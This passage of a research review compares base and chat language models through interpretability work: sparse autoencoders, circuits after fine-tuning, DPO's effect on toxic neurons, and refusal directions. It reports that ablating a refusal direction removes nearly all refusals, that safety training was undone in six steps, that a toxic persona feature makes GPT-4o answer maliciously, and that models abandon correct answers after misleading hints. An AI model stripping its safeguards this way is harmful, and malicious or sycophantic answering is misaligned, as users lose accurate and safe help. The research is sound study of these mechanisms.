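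The agreement in the early layers is less impressive than it looks, because inserting an SAE there could even lower this model's loss. If the loss can improve when information is removed, it can't easily show which SAE removes more. It is also unclear whether the result carries over to models that generate text from left to right.

If it does, base-model SAEs should be fairly well suited to research on refusal. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues chose in Llama-3-8B comes from layer 12 of 32, well within the range where SAEs have transferred. Studies of how a refusal gets its final wording would need more care, because *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* placed part of that process at layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B.

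### Which models the published SAEs come from

SAE developers differ on which version of a model to use. Google DeepMind trained the original Gemma Scope almost entirely on base models. It covered only three layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and released those SAEs for comparison.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) state in *Gemma Scope 2* that every SAE for a Gemma 3 base model comes with a version for the chat model. To make the chat version, they copied the base model's SAE and continued training it on conversations, with user prompts from two public datasets and replies from the Gemma model under study. They justify this partly by the earlier evidence that SAEs transfer. Training also converged faster than it did from scratch, and the number of active features was easier to control. Google DeepMind (2025) released the suite on 19 December 2025 and promoted it partly as a way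 to analyse chatbot behaviour.

Starting the chat SAE as a copy of the base SAE also lets researchers compare the two feature by feature, since each chat feature developed from a known base feature. But the copy may keep base features where an SAE trained from scratch would have found different ones, so similarity between the two SAEs is weak evidence that chat training did not change the model's features.

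In *Qwen-Scope*, Alibaba's Qwen team trained SAEs on six base models and one instruction-tuned model, Qwen3.5-27B. The table of models marks this exception without giving a reason. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, on the grounds that they are closer to what people use.

| SAE suite | Version of the model | Text for training the SAEs |
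|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Base, plus three layers of one chat model | Pretraining text |
| Llama Scope | Base | SlimPajama, a general text collection |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Base and chat | Pretraining text, then conversations for the chat versions |
| Qwen-Scope | Base, with one exception | In-house pretraining text |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | Chat | FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages |

The third column may matter as much as the second. The Qwen3-Instruct SAEs were trained on activations from chat models, but the text was educational web pages. If the gain that Yeo and colleagues found came mainly from conversational text, these SAEs would miss much of it. An SAE trained on text without the template also gets no training signal to learn features for the template region.

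### Base-model features that control a chat model

A reconstruction score covers thousands of features at once. Researchers can also test a single feature from a base model's SAE by changing it in the fine-tuned model and checking for the expected effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, to study why a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as incorrect advice about car maintenance, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

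They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on middle-layer activations from GPT-4o's base model, using pretraining text. They chose the base model because they hypothesised that the representations behind this kind of generalisation form during pretraining. They then applied the SAE to the chat model, before and after the harmful fine-tuning.

The researchers ran both versions on 44 test prompts, ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased, and steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. They found ten features that most strongly controlled the malicious behaviour. Adding the direction of one of these, which they call the toxic persona feature, made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers. Subtracting it suppressed such answers in the models that had become malicious.

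So a direction learned from the base model still had a strong and recognisable effect after chat training and another round of fine-tuning. The researchers could also interpret these features by looking at the pretraining documents that most strongly activated them. Yeo and colleagues likewise changed how often chat models refused by scaling features from base-model SAEs.

The OpenAI researchers selected ten features out of 2.1 million because they worked, so these successes do not show how many features keep their meaning. The method also can't find anything the base model's SAE has no feature for. If the harmful fine-tuning had created an entirely new direction, the search would have returned the nearest old features.

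### A good reconstruction from the wrong features

An SAE can reconstruct a vector accurately using features whose labels misdescribe it. Suppose the base model has one feature for fiction, with direction $(1, 0)$, and another for danger, with direction $(0, 1)$. Chat training creates a new concept, "a request to refuse", with direction $(0.7, 0.7)$. The base model's SAE can rebuild this vector exactly by activating both features at 0.7. Explained variance is 100% and the loss doesn't change, but a researcher reading the labels would conclude that the model was processing dangerous fiction.

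An SAE that relies on a mixture like this would tend to need more active features than one with a dedicated feature. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the base model's SAE used 126 features per token, while the chat model's used 101. This is only weak evidence, because in Qwen the base model's SAE used fewer features than the chat model's.

A feature can also activate on the same text after chat training but have a different effect. For example, a base model might have a feature for dangerous requests that helps it predict angry replies on a web forum. After chat training, later layers could use the same feature to produce a refusal. Explained variance wouldn't detect this change because the reconstruction would be just as good, and the description "dangerous request" would still fit the text that activates the feature. But anyone who studied the feature's effect only in the base model would be wrong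 about its effect in the chat model. Steering in the chat model can detect the change.

Two SAEs with nearly identical losses may still contain different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee feature reproducibility. In one of its comparisons, a tenfold increase in training data raised the loss recovered only from 0.972 to 0.977, so SAEs trained very differently can have almost the same score.

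Averaging also hides rare failures. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on information that only the chat model has, and the base model's SAE removes that information completely, raising the loss on that token by 5. The average loss would rise by 0.005. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, that would lower the loss recovered by 0.06 percentage points, much less than the difference between two ordinary SAEs.

Refusal could easily be such a case, because it depends heavily on the first word of the reply, which is only one prediction in a whole conversation. Researchers can look for chat-specific features more directly with crosscoders, which are trained on both models at once. They could also test an existing SAE more strictly than by average loss, by inserting its reconstruction only at positions 23 to 27 of harmful prompts and measuring the refusal score that Arditi and colleagues defined. If the score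 stayed high, the base model's features would be enough to represent the decision to refuse.

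## Do circuits found in a base model survive fine-tuning?

A sparse autoencoder shows what information a network holds at one point. A circuit also includes the steps that move and use the information, so it is harder to carry over from a base model to its chat version. A circuit survives fine-tuning if the same attention heads still take part, each head still has the same function, and changing a head's output still has the same effect on the answer.

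Shared features don't guarantee that a circuit survives fine-tuning. Suppose a head in the base model copies a person's name from earlier in a story to the end of the prompt. After fine-tuning, a different head might do the copying. An autoencoder would find the name at both positions in both models, but disabling the original head would change the answer only in the base model.

### Tracking objects in boxes

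*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham et al., 2024) checked all three conditions for one skill, tracking objects. Each prompt puts seven objects in seven lettered boxes, with phrases such as "The apple is in box F", and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". Guessing among the seven objects would give 14% accuracy.

They found the circuit in Llama-7B with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. They replaced that information with information from a scrambled prompt and measured how far the probability of the right object fell. After dropping heads that contributed less than 1%, they had 72 of the model's 1,024 heads, in four groups that act in sequence:

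1. At the "F" in the list, structure readers collect information from the surrounding phrase.
2. At the "F" in the final sentence, position detectors use it to work out where in the list the object is.
3. At the last word, "the", position transmitters pick up that position.
4. Also at the last word, value fetchers use the position to attend to "apple" and copy it.

The researchers named the first group based only on its attention pattern, but they had causal evidence for the others. In one test, the original prompt listed a document, a pot and a cross and asked about the first box. A second prompt listed different objects in different boxes and asked about the third. If copying a head's output from the second prompt's run into the original run changed the answer to "cross", the head was carrying the position "third" rather than a letter or an object's name. About 70% of the position detectors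 and transmitters passed this test.

Prakash and colleagues then kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B and replaced the output of each remaining head with that head's average output. Vicuna is a chat model trained on user-shared conversations, while Goat and FLoat were trained on arithmetic. Faithfulness is the accuracy after this replacement divided by the full model's accuracy.

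| Model | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads only | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (base) | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 1% or less. The groups also had the same functions in all four models, so this circuit meets the conditions for survival.

Vicuna is the closest case to ordinary chat tuning, but also the easiest, because its training barely changed its accuracy on the task. The prompts stop mid-sentence, so they test Vicuna on continuing text rather than answering a user through its chat template.

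The original circuit of 72 heads was no longer complete in the two arithmetic models, as its lower faithfulness scores show. When the researchers searched those models again, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones. The additional heads did the same kinds of work. The exact growth is uncertain because path patching gives no clear cutoff for how many heads to include.

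To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran Goat and Llama-7B on the same prompt and patched the output of one group of heads from Goat into Llama-7B. Patching the value fetchers alone raised Llama-7B to Goat's accuracy. Patching the position transmitters also helped substantially.

The patch works, so the two models still encode this information in compatible ways. It is weaker evidence about where the improvement arose, because the value fetchers come last and their output already reflects anything that Goat does better in the earlier steps. The gain from the position transmitters suggests that some of the improvement happened earlier.

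Damaged circuits can apparently form again. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) used corrupted training data to degrade a circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence. After more training reversed the corruption, the paper found circuits with faithfulness scores of 95% and 96%. Those scores alone don't show that the original heads had resumed their original functions.

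### Toxic neurons that stay in place

The survival of a circuit is less welcome when it does something harmful. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used direct preference optimisation (DPO), with pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. They looked for the change in the MLP layers, whose output is a sum over neurons:

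$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, the key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ activates, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron adds. The function $\sigma$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings most negative ones close to zero. Some value vectors in GPT-2 make insults and swear words more likely.

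DPO cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed the toxic value vectors. Many tiny weight changes in earlier layers shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic neurons less. If $k_i \cdot x$, the dot product of a neuron's key vector and the residual stream, falls from 3 to −1, the neuron goes from adding 3 times its value vector to adding −0.16 times it. When Lee and colleagues multiplied just seven toxic key vectors by ten, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its value before DPO.

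*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) had similarly found, in controlled experiments, that fine-tuning rarely alters an underlying ability and typically learns a thin "wrapper" over it. When the wrapper hid an ability, further training on a task that needed the ability brought it back within a few steps. The safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Qi and colleagues undid in six steps, might have added such a wrapper, although their harmful examples could also have taught the model some of the behaviour anew.

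A later test supports only part of the toxicity result. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, trained four models with DPO. They then set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to the activations they had after DPO and changed nothing else.

| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
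| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

The toxic neurons survived DPO, and all value vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their earlier versions, but bypassing those neurons explains little of the drop in toxicity. DPO made small changes to activations across the MLP layers, making some neurons that promote toxic text less active and others that suppress it more active.

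Yang and colleagues reproduced most or all of DPO's effect by patching every neuron whose contribution to toxicity had fallen. This criterion selected more than half of all MLP neurons, so the result confirms that the change is widespread but does not identify a specific mechanism.

### Knowledge, truthfulness and confidence

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their fine-tuned versions on several abilities. For factual knowledge, they used pairs of sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the model's state from the true sentence into the false one, one layer and position at a time, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE".

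In Llama-3.1-8B, the places where this worked were nearly the same before and after fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.98 or more on seven datasets. The researchers set all effects in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing, which inflates the correlations slightly. On two datasets, the largest difference at any single place reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also copied states between models. States from the base model almost always worked in the fine-tuned model, but states from the fine-tuned model often failed in the base model. Evidently, the fine-tuned model can still use the old representations of facts but has developed others that the base model cannot use. The autoencoders for Mistral-7B also transferred better from base to chat than from chat to base.

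Du and colleagues found that a truthfulness direction from the base model still worked in the chat model in both of their tests. They computed the direction as the difference between the base model's mean activations on true and false statements, then used it as a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On six datasets, its accuracy was within four points of that of a probe built from the chat model. Steering with the base model's direction also flipped the chat model's answers about as well as steering with the chat model's own.

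These prompts give four worked examples and ask for "TRUE" or "FALSE", so a base model can follow them without chat training. The results show that the chat model still distinguishes true statements from false ones in the same way, but not that this distinction determines what it tells a user in conversation.

To study confidence, Du and colleagues looked at entropy neurons, which make a model more or less certain without changing which token it ranks first. Base and fine-tuned models differ in confidence but have mostly the same entropy neurons, so they conclude that these neurons can't explain the difference. However, they identified and compared the neurons by their output weights. If fine-tuning changed how strongly the neurons activate, as DPO did with toxic neurons, the comparison would not show it.

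### A circuit that seems absent in chat format

The format of the prompt can make a surviving circuit look like a new one. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) examines why models give up a correct multiple-choice answer after any of four kinds of misleading hint, such as "I think the answer is B". In chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the researchers replaced the outputs of eight attention heads with the outputs those heads produce without the hint. This restored 69% to 92% of the correct answers the models had given up, while doing the same to eight random heads restored at most 8%.

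The base models in the study often gave in to such hints in plain text but hardly ever in chat format. The low rate in chat format is weak evidence that chat training creates the weakness, because most of the base models also rarely answered correctly in that format and so had few correct answers to give up. On questions that both the base and fine-tuned versions could answer, fine-tuning significantly lowered the rate of giving in for four of six model families and raised it for one.

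Gupta and colleagues also copied the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the chat model. The chat model gave in about as often as before, so the weakness did not come from fine-tuning's changes to those weights. The heads still received input from fine-tuned layers, though, which could have changed how the heads behaved.

Fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading hint, was enough to activate the circuit in chat format. The resulting model changed its answers in response to misleading hints at least as often as one trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting the eight heads found in Meta's chat model undid 54% to 73% of its changed answers.

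Role labels had an effect even without training. The researchers put eight turns of unrelated dialogue before the question, formatted either as chat turns or as plain question-answer pairs. Of the questions the base model could answer in both formats, it followed the hint on 46% after the chat turns and on none after the plain pairs. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and another control left it unclear whether role markers alone would produce the effect.

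### Backtracking and the timing of reasoning

Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning they stop partway, write "Wait" and try another approach. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) looked for the origin of this behavior in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek trained on a stronger model's written reasoning.

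In one experiment, a direction computed from a base model's activations made the reasoning model fine-tuned from it backtrack much more. To find the direction, researchers ran the base model on text that the reasoning model had written, averaged the base model's layer-10 states 8 to 13 tokens before each instance of backtracking, and subtracted the overall average. Adding this direction to the reasoning model increased backtracking about as much as adding a direction taken from the reasoning model itself. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Neither made the base model backtrack at any strength tested.

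The direction therefore survived fine-tuning, but its effect is new, and comparing features alone would not reveal this. The direction probably represents something more general than the word "Wait", such as doubt about the last step, because it doesn't simply make that word more likely.

The direction is only part of the mechanism. It is active in much of the text, often where no backtracking follows, and some backtracking happens without it. Random noise also made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often. Ward and colleagues studied one pair of models and present the finding as an existence proof.

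Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether a base model could reason if a reasoning model determined when to use each kind of reasoning step. They sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result, and trained one steering vector per category for the base model. The base model then solved mathematics problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's internal state to select a category and added the matching vector to the base model.

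They measured how much of the accuracy gap this hybrid closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the base model solved 71.5% of the school-level problems in GSM8K, the hybrid 90.7% and the reasoning model 93.4%, so the hybrid recovered about 88% of the gap between the other two.

The results depended heavily on the reasoning model's training method. The clearest comparison is between three models that started from Qwen2.5-32B and reached similar accuracy.

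| Reasoning model | Training | Gap recovered, GSM8K | Gap recovered, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation of a stronger model | 31.8% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% |

The hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for reinforcement learning across four models and three benchmarks. The paper reports 11% for imitation, but its results on all three benchmarks average about 8%.

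The hybrid gets more help than the title suggests, because the finished reasoning model has to run beside it and mark the points where the base model is about to diverge. Still, the researchers steered only 5% to 12% of the tokens for the models trained with reinforcement learning. Random vectors gave worse results than no steering, so the content of the vectors mattered. A good part of the gap remained on the harder benchmark.

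The low figures for imitation could mean that those models learned new ways to reason, or that Venhoff and colleagues failed to find good vectors for them. The backtracking result favours the first explanation for the pair that Ward and colleagues studied. The hybrid for that pair recovered almost nothing on any benchmark, as one would expect if the base model has the relevant direction but no mechanism that responds to it.

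### Tasks the base model could not do

Llama-7B could already track objects two-thirds of the time before fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that using tasks the base model can already do makes fine-tuning seem to change a model's circuits less than it does. They chose arithmetic tasks on which a small base model, Pythia-1.4B, did badly. On sums with numbers up to 300, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 18% to about 80%.

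Another study ranked the connections between components by importance at ten checkpoints during training and kept the top 5% as the circuit. Most of the components in the circuit stayed the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. The study describes this as the formation of a new circuit, in contrast to the object-tracking study.

Some of that difference comes from how components and connections are counted. A component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its connections does, so a connection can drop out without removing the component. A connection that leaves and returns also counts twice. But the changed connections seem to matter. When Wang and colleagues gave more trainable parameters to the five layers with the most changes, accuracy on those sums reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got them instead.

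The two studies also conflict less than they appear to. Prakash and colleagues kept a set of heads and removed the rest, but did not restrict how the remaining heads exchanged information, so their faithfulness score would not fall if fine-tuning had rewired the connections within the set. Their tests of what each group of heads does would reveal a large rewiring, but perhaps not a small one.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) report in *Thinking Sparks!* that after DeepSeek's imitation training, about two-thirds of the attention heads in a base model's circuit for competition mathematics were still active, along with many heads that had not been part of it. When they did their own supervised training on written reasoning, about half of the new heads appeared within 100 steps, and most of them lasted.

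These heads also existed in the base model, so "new" means only that they now rank as important. Park and colleagues ranked heads by comparing two prompts. The main prompt used the base model's style of answer for one circuit and the reasoning model's style for the other, so part of the difference between the circuits may come from the prompt text.

The causal evidence for the new heads is mixed. Disabling them in a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. Disabling them in the 7-billion-parameter model raised its score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

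### Supervised or reinforcement learning

Park and colleagues also trained with reinforcement learning, and far fewer heads joined the circuit. Heads joined and left as the reward rose and fell, and only a small set remained at the end. This fits the high recovery of the hybrids built from models trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own attempts, so it can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally, while imitation can train it on steps it would never have tried.

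*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training by using each to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is already a chat model, to answer science questions. The final circuit contained 68% of the original heads after reinforcement learning and 52% after supervised training. The two methods were about equal when the model had learned little of the new task, and the gap grew as it learned more.

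However, the original circuit contained 297 of the model's 576 heads, and circuits that large overlap by chance. A random set as large as the supervised model's circuit would include 46% of the original heads, so the observed 52% shows little preservation beyond chance. For reinforcement learning, the chance figure is 51% and the observed figure is 68%. The paper doesn't report how well two searches of the same unchanged model would agree, so some of the apparent loss, even under reinforcement learning, may come from variation between searches. It also describes reinforcement learning as starting from the supervised model, but its training curves show both methods starting from the original model.

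Reinforcement learning can preserve a circuit and still change behaviour considerably. Gupta and colleagues compared models just before and after their final stage of reinforcement learning, and found that misleading hints had a stronger effect after it in 12 of 13 tests. In two of the model pairs, they swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the two versions. For hints that suggest an answer, the swap moved the hints' effect on each version 61% to 73% of the way to their effect on the other. Training had changed how strongly the model used the circuit, mostly by changing where those layers attend.

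Supervised training doesn't always rewire a circuit either. Goat and FLoat had supervised training on arithmetic, and the object-tracking circuit from their base model survived with additions. That base model could already track objects. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the base model mostly failed at the task it was then trained on.

Whether the ability is new therefore seems to matter at least as much as the training method, but these studies vary both at once, along with the amount of training. For skills a base model already has, such as recalling facts, ordinary chat tuning is probably closer to the object-tracking case. Refusing harmful requests is harder to place, because it depends on whether the base model could already do so before it was trained to.

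## Could the base model already refuse?

Base models do refuse some harmful requests. But refusal has several parts, and a base model could have some of them without the others. The model needs a representation of harm that separates a request about bombs from one about cakes. It also needs a direction, or some other mechanism, that produces refusal text such as "I cannot", and a reliable link between the two so that it refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones.

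### How often base models refuse

In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench to the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (whose chat version is Vicuna 7B). They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless instructions.

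A model that apologised at random would refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often. The gap between 48% and 3% therefore shows that refusal in these base models already depended on the content of the request, though not reliably.

Newer base models refuse at similar rates. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 55% and 61% of 159 requests from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. It also searched each model for a small set of MLP neurons responsible for refusing. The search favoured neurons that could produce refusals with all other MLP neurons switched off, provided that those other neurons produced harmful answers on their own.

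The search selected fewer than 1% of the neurons. Switching them off cut the refusal rate to 0% in Llama and 0.6% in Qwen. Switching off the same number of random neurons left the rate at 38% in Llama and 23% in Qwen, so in Qwen even a random selection removed most refusals.

In a further test, the selected neurons run in isolation produced refusals to all 50 harmful requests, while the full base models refused fewer than half. A circuit that refuses so much more often than the full model might refuse every request, but Yu and colleagues tested it in isolation only on harmful ones. Separate searches of the same model found circuits that shared only 26% of their neurons. The experiment is good evidence that a base model has components that can write refusals, but weaker evidence that those components respond to the harmfulness of a request.

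### Steering a base model with the chat model's direction

The 2024 researchers also tested whether base and chat models refuse in the same way. They computed a refusal direction for each model from 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, then used the chat model's direction to steer the base model.

Adding the direction at one layer made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and also made them refuse harmless ones. Ablating the direction at every layer removed nearly all refusals in the base versions of Qwen and Gemma. The base models' own directions had similar effects.

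The ablation is the more informative result, since strong enough steering might make any fluent model write "I'm sorry". It shows that the base versions of Qwen and Gemma already refused using a direction that the chat versions also represent. The researchers concluded that chat training had strengthened an existing mechanism in these two families.

LLaMA 1 was different. Adding a direction made it refuse more, but ablation didn't significantly change how often it refused. In the chat model Vicuna, ablating the model's own direction reduced refusals, but ablating the direction from LLaMA 1 did not.

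### Did the base models learn from chatbots?

The pretraining data may have contained chatbot transcripts, which would explain these refusals. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people soon posted its replies widely online, including its refusals. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were trained after that, and many of their base models' refusals read like a chatbot's.

Developers may also have changed the data in other ways. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which would have removed examples of people complying with harmful requests. Alibaba's pretraining data for Qwen2 included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models, and the same may be true of Qwen 1.5.

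Pretraining text can make a base model safer. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes models pretrained on text with added safety reflections. Before any fine-tuning, 1.01% of attacks succeeded against the best of these models, compared with 9.89% against a model trained without the reflections. This shows that pretraining text could explain safe behavior in a base model, but not that it does so in Gemma or Qwen.

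LLaMA 1 is a better test because Meta collected its web data before ChatGPT existed. The base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a base model can refuse without having trained on ChatGPT transcripts.

LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralising. Steering LLaMA 1 along its own refusal direction often produced what the researchers call incompetent refusals, in which the model says it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out. LLaMA 1 could have learned these without seeing any chatbot text, since people on the internet often write that they can't help with something because they don't know how.

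Incompetence doesn't explain all of LLaMA 1's refusals either. The three base models refused an average of 3% of harmless instructions, so LLaMA 1 refused at most about 9% of them, even if the other two refused none. Something about the harmful requests made refusals much more likely.

The LLaMA 1 result leaves open whether transcripts created the direction that the base and chat versions of Qwen and Gemma share. LLaMA 1, which lacks a shared direction, is the only one of the three that came before ChatGPT, but it was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction. A later result suggests that recent data isn't enough. Meta trained Llama 3.1 well after ChatGPT's release, yet when Du and colleagues ablated the base model's own refusal direction, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell only from 21% to 17%.

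Another possibility is that developers gave these "base" models some undisclosed safety training. To check this, one of the researchers tested Pythia-12B, whose training data, the Pile, is public. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests, so undisclosed safety training can't be the whole explanation. That training, transcripts or filtering could each still account for part of the difference between 13% and 48%. Pythia also often wrote nonsense, which doesn't count as a refusal and may have lowered its refusal rate.

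### Does a base model represent harm?

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, argue that language models learn ethical concepts during pretraining. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones using the model's internal state at the last token of each prompt. The models came from five families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. After the first few layers, accuracy exceeded 95% and was about as high for base models as for chat models.

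These classifiers may have detected words rather than harm. The harmful requests came from safety benchmarks, and other language models wrote the ordinary ones, so the two sets differed in vocabulary and style. Zhou and colleagues take the near-chance accuracy before the first layer as evidence against overfitting. But the last position has no information about earlier words like "bomb" until the first layer, so accuracy would jump there even if the network had no concept of harm.

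Maruyama and Pace's research post comparing OLMo checkpoints shows how serious this problem is. They built harmfulness directions at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B, using seven categories of harmful prompts. On similar test prompts, the directions scored an AUC of about 0.9 at the start of training, when the network had learned nothing. When they had the test prompts reworded, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8.

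The cleanest test used harmless prompts with the same structure as the harmful ones, so that only the harmful content differed. Scores in this test began close to chance and rose fairly steadily during training, which is better evidence that a base model gradually learns to represent harm.

Maruyama and Pace then used directions from six checkpoints to steer the finished chat model, which refused about 32% of an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The earliest directions either made the output incoherent or had no reliable effect. Pretraining directions from about step 100,000 onward changed the refusal rate as expected, but much less than directions from after pretraining did.

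The chat model therefore still responds to a harmfulness direction that formed before chat training. The later directions have a larger effect, for at least two possible reasons. Fine-tuning shifted the model's representations of all seven kinds of harm together, so the older directions may no longer align with the finished model's representations. The later directions also come from models that refuse most harmful requests, so they probably encode some refusal as well as harm.

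Reblitz-Richardson measured a similar shift in OLMo-3 for directions that separate moral text from neutral text. These directions had settled by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees (a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with the base model's directions), and later training left them there. Chat training seems to have changed the direction of the existing representation rather than replaced it.

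### Why the refusal direction transfers better from chat to base

Du and colleagues appear to contradict the 2024 steering results. They conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction has little effect in the chat model. They tested two of the same model pairs, one Qwen and one Gemma, in which the chat model's direction had worked on the base model.

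They ablated directions on harmful requests and added them on harmless ones. The table shows the refusal rates of the chat models.

| Chat model | Harmful, unchanged | Own direction ablated | Base direction ablated | Harmless, unchanged | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 9% |
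| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 68% | 27% |

The Qwen result doesn't fit their conclusion well. Ablating the base model's direction removed 72 of the 85 points, nearly as many as ablating the chat model's own direction. So the direction transfers both ways in Qwen, at least for stopping refusals.

The figures for adding a direction are harder to interpret because Du and colleagues added each direction at its original length, while the 2024 researchers adjusted the strength. A base model's direction could fail just because it is short. Length doesn't affect ablation, so the 87% in Gemma is stronger evidence that something changed.

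Both Gemma results can still be true, because they test different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one axis of the residual stream represents harm and another produces refusal text. In the base model, harmful requests shift the state by $(3, 1)$, a clear signal of harm and a weak push toward refusing. In the chat model they shift it by $(3, 9)$, so the harm signal is the same size and only the push toward refusing has grown.

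Ablating the chat model's direction from the base model's state gives

$$(3, 1) - 0.6 \times (1, 3) = (2.4, -0.8)$$

so the push toward refusing disappears. Ablating the base model's direction from the chat model's state gives

$$(3, 9) - 1.8 \times (3, 1) = (-2.4, 7.2)$$

so four-fifths of the push remains. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6 in both cases, yet ablation stops refusals in only one of them.

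A base model's refusal direction would lean toward harm because the model answers many of the harmful prompts used to compute it. Reblitz-Richardson found a hint of this in OLMo-3, where the base model's refusal direction had a component of 0.33 in the moral directions, compared with 0.14 for the chat model's. However, 0.33 is only slightly above 0.29, the study's upper limit for chance.

Low similarity between directions can also come from how researchers choose them. In Llama-3.1-8B, Du and colleagues took the base model's direction from the fourth-to-last token of the prompt and the chat model's from the last. In the plain format they used for the base model, the fourth-to-last token is probably the end of the user's request, where Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness rather than refusal. So the comparison may partly be between a harm direction and a refusal direction.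 This doesn't apply to Gemma, where both directions came from the last token and the same layer.

### How the prompt format changes the answer

A chat model's template is fixed, but a researcher has to choose one for a base model, and the choice can change the result. Qwen's base model worked with its chat template. Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until the 2024 researchers replaced the role name "model" with "assistant" and added colons. For LLaMA 1 they used only the labels "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:", leaving out Vicuna's usual system prompt, which describes an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", so that the base model couldn't pick up the behaviour from the prompt.

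That text can greatly change how often a base model refuses. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests with plain labels and 100% with Vicuna's system prompt. Many of these refusals were incompetent, and there is no matching figure for harmless requests, so Pythia may have refused nearly everything. Still, its weights were the same in both tests, so a base model's refusal rate depends on the prompt as well as the model.

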